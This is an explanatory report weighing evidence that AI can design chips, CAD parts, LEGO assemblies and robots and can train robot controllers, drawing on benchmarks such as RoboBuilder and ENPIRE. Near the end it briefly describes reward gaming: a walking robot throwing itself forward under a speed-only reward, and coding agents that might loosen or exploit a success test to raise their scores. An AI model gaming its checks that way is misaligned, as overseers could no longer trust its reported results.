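| Circuit | What it does | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies two 16-bit numbers | 56% |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the results | 21% |
| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% |
| Matrix unit | Multiplies whole tables of numbers | 10% less area |
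| SIMD unit | Applies one instruction to many numbers at once | 8% less area |

The first three gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't made clear whether they refer to speed, power, area or a combination. The area figures are clearer, but they apply only to parts of the chip. If the matrix units took up 40% of the chip and the SIMD units 10%, the two savings together would free 4.8% of its area.

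The baseline is also uncertain. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted circuits improved on the timing and power of the "initial blocks", under operating conditions that OpenAI didn't specify. If those blocks were first drafts, engineers would probably have improved them too, given more time.

People seem to have designed Jalapeño's architecture, since OpenAI has never claimed that AI did. They chose, for example, to keep each part of the chip close to its own slice of memory so that less data has to travel. OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with networking technology and the "silicon implementation", which normally includes the physical layout, and a third company, Celestica, with work on the circuit boards and racks. OpenAI's announcements don't credit AI with placing or routing the chip, so Jalapeño supports premise 3, on chip logic, more than premise 4.

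AI's contribution to the chip's software is easier to measure. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI also used its newest models to get three open language models working well on the chip in less than two months, though it hadn't originally planned to run them there. The agents had good tools for checking this work, including a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues.

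OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI supplied these numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in person. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are the fairer comparison, and Jalapeño's lead over those is less certain because the software for both is immature. The results also depend heavily on an architecture that people designed, so we can't tell from them how much AI helped.

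#### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, whereas Shan and colleagues give about 16 months. Both can be true because they start counting at different points:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and starts design work |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | The team writes the first RTL |
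| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces that samples are running in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes performance results |

The February date follows from ServeTheHome's account, in which the nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out. The longer figure includes hiring the team and deciding what kind of chip to build. A summary line in OpenAI's June announcement also refers to nine months "from design to production", which is wrong if production means making chips in quantity. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027.

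#### How much of the speed came from AI

OpenAI believes this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its type. It attributes the speed to a combination of close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience, and its own AI models. Shan and colleagues are convinced that AI helped, but add that OpenAI also spent a lot of money, hired an excellent team and made pragmatic decisions. The chip also didn't have to be compatible with any older products.

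Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have taken without AI. Suppose it would have needed 15 months from the first RTL to tape-out. Even if AI deserved all the credit for the six months saved, it would have made that stage about 1.7 times as fast and the whole project, including the first seven months, about 1.4 times as fast (16 months instead of 22). If Broadcom's experience and the fresh start account for half of the saving, AI made the whole project about 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI also sells the models whose contribution it is describing, so its account isn't independent.

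The timing suggests that AI could do more for the next chip. The team designed Jalapeño between mid-2024 and tape-out in November 2025, when the best public models had time horizons of a few hours at most. Shan and colleagues write that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol helped design it, but METR tested that model only in June 2026, seven months after tape-out. The model is more likely to have been used for the software or for the revised version of the chip, which was already at the factory in August. OpenAI is now well into developing a second generation. Newer models can contribute much more to that design, but the engineers will also start from a working chip, so a shorter schedule won't show how much time AI saved.

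## Designing mechanical parts and choosing components

Premise 5 of the chain is that AI's skill extends to choosing the shapes and materials of mechanical parts and deciding which parts to buy instead of make. Agents can now turn an engineering drawing of a single part into an editable computer model fairly accurately. They are much worse at designing objects whose parts have to move and do a job. Language models also choose motors and batteries badly when they pick straight from a catalogue. They are more useful for writing down the constraints so that a solver can choose.

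### A bracket as a program

A CAD program builds a part much as a machinist would, starting with a simple solid and then cutting it or adding to it. This one makes a flat bracket with two bolt holes, using CadQuery, a free Python library:

```
import cadquery as cq

length, width, thickness = 60, 20, 4    # millimetres
hole, spacing = 5.5, 40

bracket = (cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
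    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .pushPoints([(-spacing/2, 0), (spacing/2, 0)])
    .hole(hole))
```

The five numbers are the parameters. The operations make a block, select its top face, mark two points 40 mm apart and drill a hole through the block at each point. To make the bracket thicker, an engineer changes one number and runs the program again.

The program describes a perfect bracket, which no workshop can make, so the engineer also has to set tolerances, the errors the workshop is allowed. Suppose two 5 mm bolts hold the bracket to a frame, and the spacing can be off by 0.2 mm on both the bracket and the frame. In the worst case, the spacing of the holes differs from the spacing of the bolts by 0.4 mm. Holes of 5.5 mm can absorb a difference of 0.5 mm, so the bracket fits even if the drill makes them 0.1 mm too small. Holes of 5.2 mm would absorb only 0.2 mm, and some brackets wouldn't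 fit.

Many benchmarks score a part by its overlap with a reference shape, which is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. For this bracket, the overlap can be very misleading:

| Mistake | Overlap with the correct bracket | Does it bolt on? |
|---|---|---|
| No holes | 96.0% | No |
| Holes 42 mm apart | 98.1% | No |
| Holes 5.2 mm wide | 99.6% | Not always |
| Plate 3 mm thick | 75.0% | Yes |

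The only version that always bolts on gets by far the lowest score. It would be only 42% as stiff in bending, which may or may not matter. The overlap is also the same whether the bracket is steel or nylon. A pocket with perfectly sharp inner corners can score 100% even though a round milling cutter can't make it. Software can calculate how far a bracket bends under a given load, but an engineer has to decide which loads to expect, such as someone standing on it.

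### Parts from pictures, text and drawings

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test more than the outline of a part. The benchmark has 17,900 CadQuery programs from 106 families of parts, such as bevel gears, springs and twist drills. About half the families follow industrial standards. Models had to write a program from four views of a part, edit an existing program, and answer questions about a part from its picture or its code.

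The models, which date from spring 2026 or earlier, often got the overall shape right but made engineering mistakes. They left out small features, misread parameters, and replaced difficult operations with easier ones, such as extruding a flat outline where the part needed a profile swept along a curve. Changing a single number in a program was nearly solved, but edits that combined several changes were still hard. Training a small open model on the benchmark helped much less with new families than with those it had trained on, which is a bad sign for direct transfer.

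Zhang and colleagues score edits by how much of the gap between the original part and the target the model closes. When the task is to add the two holes to the bracket, a model that changes nothing scores zero, although the unedited part already overlaps the target by 96%. But a model that drills the holes 42 mm apart still scores 53%, even though its bracket doesn't fit.

Newer models have since done a harder test, working as agents in FreeCAD, a free design program. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, gave 100 tasks to 13 combinations of model and agent software. Each part gets a geometry score g, based on measurements such as volume and surface area, and a specification score s, based on how many named dimensions are right, usually to within 1%. The result is

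2gs / (g + s),

which is zero if either score is zero. This is much stricter than overlap. The bracket without holes has 4.1% too much volume, and the volume marks run out at 1%. The bracket with badly spaced holes has exactly the right volume, but one of its five dimensions is wrong, so it can score at most 89%.

These are the results as of 24 September 2026:

| Task | Number of tasks | Best average score | Model | Attempts scoring zero, all systems |
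|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a part from text | 30 | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.6% |
| Create a part from text, then edit it | 30 | 44.4% | GPT-6 Astra | 41.5% |
| Rebuild a part from a drawing | 40 | 84.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.5% |
| All tasks | 100 | 61.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.2% |

The biggest recent gain was on tasks that start from a drawing. Claude Opus 5 scored 62.6% on these, 22 points below its successor with the same agent software, while the two models were within about three points of each other on the text tasks. But an engineer who has made a dimensioned drawing has already designed the part, so rebuilding it from the drawing is transcription, though skilled and useful. The text tasks also supply most of the design decisions, and one lists 86 dimensions for a single plate.

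In another text task, the part was a connector with a fork at one end and a split ring at the other. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 44 named dimensions right but scored only 42%, because its geometry score was 0.27. A correct shape can lose up to half of its geometry marks if its surface is divided into different faces. The score was lower than that, so the shape itself must have been wrong somewhere that none of the 44 dimensions covered. An engineer looking at the part might notice the error at once.

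The 1% tolerance also doesn't depend on what a part is for. It allows an error of 0.2 mm on the seat for a 20 mm bearing, where a good fit typically requires accuracy of about 0.01 mm. Chen and colleagues state that their checks don't certify that the parts can be manufactured.

GPT-6 Astra took about 14 minutes and $3 per task, so a company could easily afford ten attempts at every part. It would then need a way to choose the best one. Both benchmarks compare parts with a reference, but a new part doesn't have one. Much of part design therefore belongs to Greenblatt's intermediate class of tasks, which a company can check in training but an agent can't easily check while it works.

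### Stable assemblies and useful machines

LEGO design shows how well agents can do when they can use a good checker as they work. *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu et al., 2026) gave agents 300 written descriptions of LEGO models, some of which called for 400 to 4,000 pieces. The agents could search for pieces, join them, view the result and run a program that tested for collisions and stability. When a design failed, the program identified the pieces at fault.

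With the tools, GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 300 descriptions. Without them, only 40% of its designs were valid. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also reached 100% with the tools but produced only one valid design without them. Removing the tools hardly changed how Astra's designs looked. A vision model scored them as meeting 95% of the requirements in the descriptions with the tools and 94% without. A design that looks right may therefore be impossible to build, and the agents reliably avoided such designs only when they had feedback from a program.

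The stability test treats connected pieces as one rigid block and ignores how firmly the studs grip, so a design that passes could still sag or come apart when handled. The designs are also sculptures, with no function to perform. People familiar with LEGO design picked out the human-made model in 323 of 360 comparisons with AI designs. This suggests that the AI designs are less well crafted, though the human models showed different subjects and the study predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

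Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMBuild*, asked for objects that work. They gave 30 AI systems the names and pictures of 200 objects, from toys and furniture to a robot arm, a ventilator and a 3D printer. The agents had to find or create the parts, put them together, define the joints, and specify materials and an order of assembly. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Quality | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
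|---|---|---|
| Parts do not collide | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Structure is stable | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Materials | 80.4 | 84.4 |
| Order of assembly | 60.9 | 58.7 |
| Working parts are all present | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Joints and their movement | 41.7 | 42.7 |
| Object can be operated in simulation | 19.2 | 22.1 |

Claude Opus 5 scored 22.1 for operation, the highest of any system in the results table. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues put the best scores in the mid-30s, which doesn't match the table. Scores fall steadily from qualities that depend only on shape to those that depend on the object's purpose.

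Part of the problem was that the request gave only a name and a picture, which left the agent to work out what a ventilator must do. When Liu and colleagues added a description of the object's functions, based on Wikipedia, the operation score rose by an average of 12 points. Three rounds of feedback and revision raised scores by only about 2% overall. The agents were thus better at meeting requirements than at discovering them. In a real project, an engineer discovers many of the requirements by talking to the people who will use the machine. But missing requirements don't fully explain the low scores, because Claude Opus 5 would still have scored only about 34 if it had gained the average 12 points.

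LMBuild's objects were tested only digitally, with geometric checks, simulated motion and the judgement of vision models. Robot engineering tasks seem to expose the same weakness. One task in RLE-Bench, a Harvard-led benchmark, requires a mobile base that lets various robot arms reach objects on shelves. Na Li, who leads the project, warns of designs that look reasonable until someone considers the physics of the whole system, as Gabiś (2026) reports in *Czy AI może stworzyć roboty na własną rękę?*.

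### Choosing components as a problem with constraints

Robot builders buy most of their motors, batteries, sensors and circuit boards. Each choice limits the others, so a designer can't simply take the best motor and the best battery. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, treat the choice as a set of constraints. For a small quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, the battery's voltage must suit the motors, the propellers must fit inside the frame, and the drone must be able to hover for ten minutes with a 300 g load. The power it needs to hover, in watts, is

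P = (mg)^(3/2) / (0.55 × √(2ρA)),

where m is the total mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of air and A the area that the four propellers sweep. The hovering time is 80% of the battery's energy divided by P plus 5 watts for other equipment.

Suppose the drone weighs 500 g without its load and has 5-inch propellers. It needs about 113 watts to hover. A 24.4 watt-hour battery keeps it in the air for 594 seconds, which is six seconds too few. A battery that stores 36% more energy but weighs 70 g more raises the time by only 21%, to 718 seconds, and reduces the load the drone can lift by 70 g.

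The parts catalogues for the quadcopter allowed over 77 billion combinations, and those for a line-following robot allowed over 21 trillion. Testing all 21 trillion at a million per second would take about eight months. A constraint solver avoids most of this work by ruling out many combinations at once. If a battery's voltage is too high for a motor, for example, the solver can drop every design that contains both. It returns the designs for which any improvement in cost, speed or payload would make at least one of the other two worse.

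Someone still has to write the constraints. Wilhelm and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to draft them as equations from the requirements and a list of the properties in the catalogues, such as mass and voltage. A designer then corrected the equations and added missing ones, sometimes by asking the model to revise its work. The final versions had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the line-following robot.

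### Direct choices and an expert's model

For comparison, GPT-5.5 also chose parts directly from the same catalogues, 15 times for each robot. Of the 30 designs, 23 broke at least one of the final constraints. The other seven could not be confirmed to meet them because the catalogue entries for some parts lacked a necessary figure, such as the power a motor can sustain.

GPT-5.5 is a weak baseline because it had neither the equations nor the solver when it chose parts. A coding agent with the same catalogues could write its own equations and run a free solver, so the result is mainly a reason not to let a language model choose parts without calculating.

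The constraints themselves are also open to dispute. An expert independently wrote a model of the line-following robot, and the solver found the best designs under each version:

| Source of the designs | Designs | Met all constraints of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's model | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Model written with GPT-5.5 | 34 | 7 (21%) |

A design can therefore fail a set of constraints without failing in a physical test. The two models differed most in how they treated the battery. The expert counted all of its listed energy, while the model written with GPT-5.5 allowed for losses and counted only part of it. Counting all of the battery's energy would also let the quadcopter design above that fell six seconds short pass with more than two minutes to spare.

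The solver guarantees that its designs are the best possible under the equations it receives, so errors in the equations carry over into the designs. Wilhelm and colleagues went back to an early draft for the line-following robot and found that 19 of its 43 best designs broke the final constraints. The other 24 were all worse than designs from the final version. The later revisions added drag where the rear of the robot touches the floor, used more cautious estimates and took earlier physical observations into account. A language model can suggest that friction matters, but someone has to measure how much there is on a particular robot. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report building a robot from any of the chosen parts, a test that would show whose battery assumption is closer to the truth.

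## Designing whole robots and testing them in the real world

Premise 6 of the chain is that AI can also design whole robots that work when built. Coding agents can now use stock parts to design small robots that cross simple obstacles. After a simulator was calibrated against real tests, about two-thirds of the designs that passed in it also crossed the real course, compared with none before. The agents do much worse on harder obstacles, and none has designed a single robot that crosses all ten of the easiest ones.

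### Why body and controller depend on each other

Co-design means designing a robot's body and its controller together. *BodyGen* (2025) proposes a faster way to do this and identifies the complex dependence between body and control as one of the field's persistent difficulties.

Suppose a walking robot can have short or long legs, and its controller can take quick or slow steps. The robot's speed in metres per second might then be:

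| | Quick steps | Slow steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Long legs | 0 (it falls over) | 1.2 |

A designer who starts with short legs and quick steps finds that longer legs make the robot fall and that slower steps halve its speed, so changing one thing at a time never leads to the best robot. Bodies are also hard to compare, because a good body with an unsuitable controller looks like a bad body. A fair comparison requires a controller made for each body. If training a controller takes an hour, comparing 1,000 bodies takes 1,000 hours of computing.

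### The sim-to-real gap

Nobody can build thousands of bodies, so co-design relies on simulation and suffers from any sim-to-real gap between simulated and built behaviour. Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBuilder*, turn this into a number, the probability

P(fails when built | passes in simulation).

If 100 designs pass in simulation and 30 of them fail on the real course, the gap is 30%. This number leaves out designs that the simulator rejected but that would have worked, because people rarely build designs that failed in simulation.

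Engineers who already have a robot can adjust the simulator until it matches the robot. In co-design, the body changes with every attempt, so the simulator must also be accurate for robots that nobody has built yet.

### Who decides what a robot can look like

Co-design methods differ mostly in how much people decide in advance. At Northwestern University, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) used a search program to combine identical legs in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*. Ha, Liu and Song (2026), in *Transformer Transformer*, trained a generative model on many robots and their movements. RoboBuilder, a benchmark from MIT, gives coding agents a set of parts.

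| Step | Legged metamachines | Transformer Transformer | RoboBuilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people define | One leg module and its connectors | Families of robots, such as four-legged robots with an arm | 132 types of part and the building rules |
| How a new body arises | A program chooses how to connect modules | A model generates a body for a requested movement | An agent writes a list of parts and connections |
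| Where the controller comes from | Training from scratch for each body | Existing controllers or the model itself | The agent writes timed motor commands |
| How designs compete | Simulated walking | The model's own prediction, then simulation | Simulated crossing of an obstacle |

### Legged metamachines

A metamachine is a robot made of smaller robots, called modules. Each module has two rods joined by a sphere, which holds a motor, a battery and a small computer. A module can roll and jump by itself. It has 18 connection points, so there are 435 ways to join two modules and roughly 100 billion ways to join five.

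Yu and colleagues first generated 500,000 random combinations and trained a network to compress each one into eight numbers. This turned a huge set of separate choices into a continuous space that a program can search in small steps. For each candidate body, the program tried 4,096 starting poses and kept the best. It then trained a controller for that body in simulation, scored the result, and used all the scores so far to pick the next bodies.

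This last step is called Bayesian optimisation. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), an announcement of the journal version, instead describes mutation and selection, with the program "breeding" the best designs. The two accounts may describe different versions of the work. Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer trials than mutation and selection, which helps when every trial includes training a controller.

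The team built three of the designs that the program found, one each with three, four and five modules. The robots moved across brick, grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots, although their controllers had been trained only on flat simulated ground. On a real flat surface, their order from fastest to slowest was the same as in simulation. Three robots would match that order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the simulator can rank designs. The evidence that designs and controllers transfer from simulation to reality is much stronger, because all three robots worked outdoors without further training.

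The search program was only partly responsible for these results. People had designed the module and its connectors, which withstand a pull of 3.5 kilonewtons (the weight of about 350 kg), so the program was unlikely to choose a body that would come apart. During training, the simulator varied the robot's mass, friction and rod lengths and sometimes delayed its commands. The controllers could use sensors in the modules to respond when something held back a leg.

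Northwestern's announcement emphasises that the robots keep moving after they lose a leg. In the 2025 paper, the physical damage tests used a hand-designed four-legged robot with a controller trained on several kinds of damage. The automatically designed robots could walk, jump and turn themselves upright. Yu and colleagues concede that the most agile legged robots may still outmanoeuvre them.

### A model that generates robots

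Ha and colleagues began by recording 76 movements of a handheld gripper, such as tossing, scrubbing and opening drawers, and kept 20 for testing. They also used existing recordings of two-handed dishwashing. They then generated many variations on three kinds of robot: a fixed arm, a four-legged robot with an arm, and a wheeled robot with two arms. Controllers made each robot follow the recorded movements in simulation. The team trained 128 controllers for the four-legged robots, one for each combination of seven yes-or-no design choices.

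The model learned from the bodies together with their motions and motor commands. Like many image generators, it is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. A user supplies the path that the robot's hand should follow and a formula for scoring robots, such as one that rewards accuracy and penalises weight. At each step, the model predicts both a body and how that body would move. A program scores this prediction, calculates which small changes to the body would raise the score, and adjusts the body before the next step. The process runs for many robots in parallel and returns the one with the best predicted score.

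A simulator must compute thousands of moments in order, while the model processes a few of them at once. The model could therefore generate and score 128 bodies much faster than a standard evolutionary program could simulate five. Its designs for fixed arms and wheeled robots were also better. Its predictions were less accurate for four-legged robots, which can fall over.

The model can't generate robots outside the range of its training data. If it was trained only on four-legged robots, it can't generate one with six legs, and it can't make an arm longer than the longest in its training data. Its scoring formulas also can't include structural strength. These limits make it better suited to adapting a familiar type of robot than to inventing a new one.

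#### Flinging a cloth

To test the model in the real world, the team used it to redesign ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, for flinging a cloth open. An arm twice as long moves its hand twice as fast when its joints turn at the same speed, but the motor needs about twice the torque to give the same load the same acceleration. The best length therefore depends on the movement and the motors. The model's design had arms long enough for the whole movement but light enough for ALOHA's motors. The arms hung upside down behind the workspace so that they could swing the cloth underarm instead of overhead.

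The hand's error in following its path fell from 13.0 to 3.5 cm, and the highest joint speed fell from 2.57 to 1.82 radians per second. The improvement held even though the model left out air resistance and the weight of the cloth. But ALOHA is a general-purpose robot, so a version specialised for one movement ought to beat it. These figures also measure how the arms moved, not how flat the cloth ended up.

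### RoboBuilder's tasks and budget

RoboBuilder, released in November 2026, is the most direct test of premise 6 so far because people built and tested almost every robot that passed its main tasks in simulation. The agents ran on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They had about 3,000 plastic pieces that fit toy building bricks, including gears, chains, wheels and motors.

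The ten obstacles were a ramp, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, steps, bumps, a seesaw, a wall and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each had three levels of difficulty. A robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright for five seconds. It also had to pass in simulation when it started 1 mm off its line and when its commands came 50 milliseconds late. The control programs were fixed lists of timed motor commands, so the robots couldn't sense a problem and react to it.

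The agents had a fixed number of simulations for each task:

| Task | Simulations allowed | Simulations used by all four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cross one obstacle at one level | 30, plus 30 with a 3D-printed part if the first 30 fail | 3,538 |
| Make the robot lighter, then faster | 50 for each | 11,689 |
| Cross all ten easy obstacles with one robot | 300 | 1,200 |

The total is 16,427 simulations of 12,774 distinct designs. Most of these went into making robots lighter or faster, and the team built only one of the resulting designs. The number of designs is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to get a robot across.

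Nehme and colleagues built 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and testing. They used 26 of them to calibrate the simulator. Another 87 came from the obstacle tasks, four were meant to cross everything, and 18 were redesigns of robots that had failed.

RoboBuilder's agents passed 86 of 120 tasks in the calibrated simulator. This is far better than in LMBuild, where agents rarely produced an object that could be operated. RoboBuilder's agents had a clearly stated goal and a simulator that tested whether they had met it.

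Random search and an evolutionary program passed no tasks when given the same parts and 30 simulations per task. With 300 simulations on the easiest level, they passed in three of 20 runs. They built vehicles with wheels or treads, whereas the agents also tried legs, swinging arms and trolleys that hang from the rope. Northwestern's search program avoided this problem because its designers had already narrowed the choice to one capable module. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search program might do better.

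The agents' engineering knowledge wasn't enough by itself. When models had to give a single answer without using the simulator, the best one passed two of 30 tasks.

### Why none of the first 15 robots crossed

The first simulator used public data about the parts, with estimates where data was missing. It passed 15 early designs. The team built all of them, and none crossed the real course in 44 tries.

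Tyres gripped the boards less than they did in simulation. Long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted away from each other, and loads shifted on slopes. One kind of pin, which holds two beams at an angle by friction, resisted a torque of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, less than a fifth of the 24.5 used in the simulator. Any design that relied on such a joint could therefore hold its shape in simulation but collapse when built.

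Because the agents had kept revising until the simulator accepted a design, they had also selected for its errors.

### Measurements and videos

Nehme and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to correct the simulator. It requested simple measurements, which people made by tilting the boards until parts began to slide and hanging bricks from joints until the joints gave way. The measured values then replaced the estimates.

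The agent also compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs, moment by moment. It adjusted the simulator's parameters and added missing effects, such as joints that peel apart, gears that slip and batteries that weaken under load. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the outcomes in one set of videos and still agreed with a second set.

The corrected simulator predicted 35 of 38 outcomes, including nine of ten in the second set. The robots designed afterwards were an independent test, unlike the second set, whose results had influenced which changes were kept.

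### How many robots crossed

| Level | Tasks | Passed in simulation | Crossed when built | Crossed after one round of redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 37 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | not attempted |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | |

The headline success rate of 66% is 57 of the 86 robots that had passed in simulation. On the two easier levels, 49 of 67 robots succeeded (73%), and redesign raised this to 62 (93%). These percentages exclude tasks on which an agent never produced a design that passed in simulation. Across all 120 tasks, the agents' first designs succeeded in just under half.

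The rise from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 is also between different sets of designs, so the better simulator may not explain all of it. The corrected simulator predicts the right outcome for 20 of the 22 original designs (15 that had passed and seven that hadn't), but the agent had fitted it to videos of those same robots.

The real-world test was fairly lenient, because a robot counted as successful if it reached the goal in one of up to three tries. On the two easier levels, 127 of 188 tries succeeded, or 68%. Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks in simulation, with 24 to Astra's 23, but Astra had more robots that crossed the real course, with 17 to Opus's 15.

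Designs with fewer pieces were more likely to cross. The median design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest design that passed the same task. The main task rewarded the agents only for passing, so they had no reason to keep their robots simple.

### Redesigning after a failure

Each agent received the videos of its failures on the two easier levels. It had to describe what went wrong and could then make a small change to its copy of the simulator. An automatic check accepted the change only if the old design now failed in simulation too. The agent then designed a new robot, which had to pass at least three of five simulations with slightly different motors and starting conditions.

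In one case, Opus 5.5 built a robot with spoked wheels that climbed the bumps in simulation but spun against a ridge in reality. The agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck too. The agent's new design had rotating legs driven by worm gears and crossed the real bumps.

Redesign removed 13 of the 18 failures. It isn't clear how much the corrected friction values contributed, because the agents also had the videos, more simulations and a stricter test. Some of the original failures came from uneven assembly or gears fitted too tightly, so a second copy of the same robot might have crossed the obstacle. Nehme and colleagues built each design only once, so we can't tell whether the redesigned robots succeeded because of better design or better assembly. They also faced the same obstacle that the agent had just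 seen on video. The 93% success rate therefore measures how well agents repair a known failure, and the rate for their next new design would probably be closer to 73%.

### Harder obstacles

At the hardest level, only eight of the 40 tasks ended with a robot that crossed the terrain. No agent got a real robot over the ramp, the gap, the steps or the wall, or around the U-turn. The level-3 steps are typical. Three agents had robots that climbed them in simulation, but the physical versions of all three failed.

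The agents tended to stay with their first idea, and only 4% of their revisions changed the machine's basic concept. In failed runs, they typically ran 33 simulations in a row without progress. On average, switching to a new kind of design improved their best result three to four times as much as refining the old one.

Trying more ideas wouldn't necessarily help the agents. Sonnet 5.5 tried the most and passed the fewest tasks, while Opus 5.5 tried few and passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs. Nehme and colleagues think the strongest agent's main advantage is the engineering knowledge it already has, which lets it start near a workable design. This fits the idea of direct transfer, at least for machines that resemble ones people have written about.

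Luck also affected the results because each agent attempted each task only once. Opus 5.5, for example, failed the middle ramp in simulation and then passed the steeper one with a printed part.

### One robot for ten obstacles

The last task was to design one robot body for all ten obstacles at the easiest level. The agents could write a separate program for each obstacle. They had to 3D-print the body's structure but could still use the stock motors, wheels and gears.

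| Agent | Obstacles passed with separate robots, in simulation | Passed with one robot, in simulation | Crossed with one robot, when built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 5 | 6 |

The obstacles require conflicting designs. A robot needs a high chassis for the bumps, a narrow one for the bridge, a long reach for the wall, and, for the rope, a light body that can hang from above. An agent with a separate robot for each obstacle never has to resolve these conflicts, but the designer of almost any useful machine does.

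Two of the robots crossed one more obstacle in reality than in simulation, so the corrected simulator was sometimes too strict.

Dividing the work among several agents helped somewhat. Nehme and colleagues assigned a specialist agent to each obstacle and had another agent combine the designs. In the best versions, Opus 5.5, Astra and Sol each solved seven obstacles in simulation. An early version had reduced Opus's total to two. Each version ran only once. Astra's specialists could solve nine obstacles with separate robots, but the combined robot failed at the rope and the U-turn.

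### From toy bricks to industrial machines

The final robots in RoboBuilder typically weighed about half a kilogram, and a design that works at that size can't simply be enlarged. A robot ten times as long in every direction would weigh 1,000 times as much, or about 500 kg. The cross-sections of its beams and joints would be only 100 times as large, so the material would bear ten times the stress. Lifting an arm would take about 10,000 times the torque, because the arm would be 1,000 times as heavy and its weight would act ten times as far from the joint.

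Industrial machines also have to do things that RoboBuilder doesn't test. Its robots have no sensors, and a run lasts seconds. A factory robot has to repeat its work for years without its bearings wearing out or its frame cracking, and stop safely when something goes wrong. Nehme and colleagues write that full-size machines would need much stronger checks, since agents could produce designs that no one understands and that fail unsafely.

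Calibration would also be far more expensive for a large machine. RoboBuilder's calibration took 26 small robots and about 27 hours of building and testing, and repairing a broken joint only meant pressing two bricks back together. A company designing a 500 kg machine would have to break expensive parts to find out when its joints give way.

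## Writing and training robot controllers

Unlike RoboBuilder's robots, most useful robots need a controller that responds to what their sensors detect. Premise 7 of the chain is that AI can produce such controllers. Coding agents can now train robot arms to do some precise jobs with almost no failures, once people have set up the equipment and shown the agents what success looks like. General-purpose AI models can also control an arm directly. They handle unfamiliar tabletop tasks much more reliably than some leading models built for robots, but they are slow.

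### Demonstrations, simulation and practice

A controller often sends new motor commands 30 to 50 times a second. Engineers have three main ways to make one.

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. A network then learns to predict the commands the person would give in each situation. *LingBot-VA 2.0*, a model described in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), needed 20 such demonstrations per task.

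The most general controllers trained by imitation are vision-language-action models, which start from a model trained on pictures and text and can therefore follow written instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. A network that copies a mixed set of recordings tends to average good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, so the model can learn even from failed attempts. When the robot is running, they prompt the model for fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes.

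Small errors are dangerous for a controller trained to imitate demonstrations because they lead to situations that no demonstrator encountered. A robot that receives 50 commands a second gets 1,000 in 20 seconds. If each had a 0.1% chance of causing an error the robot couldn't recover from, it would finish only 37% of its 20-second runs.

In reinforcement learning, which AlphaChip also used, the network learns from its own attempts, and a program called a reward function scores each one. Engineers usually do this in simulation, where a fall can't damage the robot. They have to write the reward function carefully, because if it counts only forward speed, a walking robot may learn to throw itself forward.

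A network can also practise on a real robot, which avoids errors in simulated physics. But each attempt takes real time, and someone has to judge the result and reset the scene. A robot that needs a minute for each attempt and reset can make 1,440 attempts a day running nonstop. Simulators can run thousands a minute, as Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *ENPIRE*.

### ENPIRE

Much of this work is programming. ENPIRE, a system from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, assigns the programming to coding agents. It has eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent.

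For each task, people first record a few minutes of successes and failures, and an agent writes a success test, which is a program that tells them apart. For a zip tie, for example, the program uses two cameras to check whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view can mislead. The agent also writes a routine that resets the scene, and people assess the agent's work. After that, the agents can't change the success test, so they can't raise their scores by loosening it, though they could still exploit its errors.

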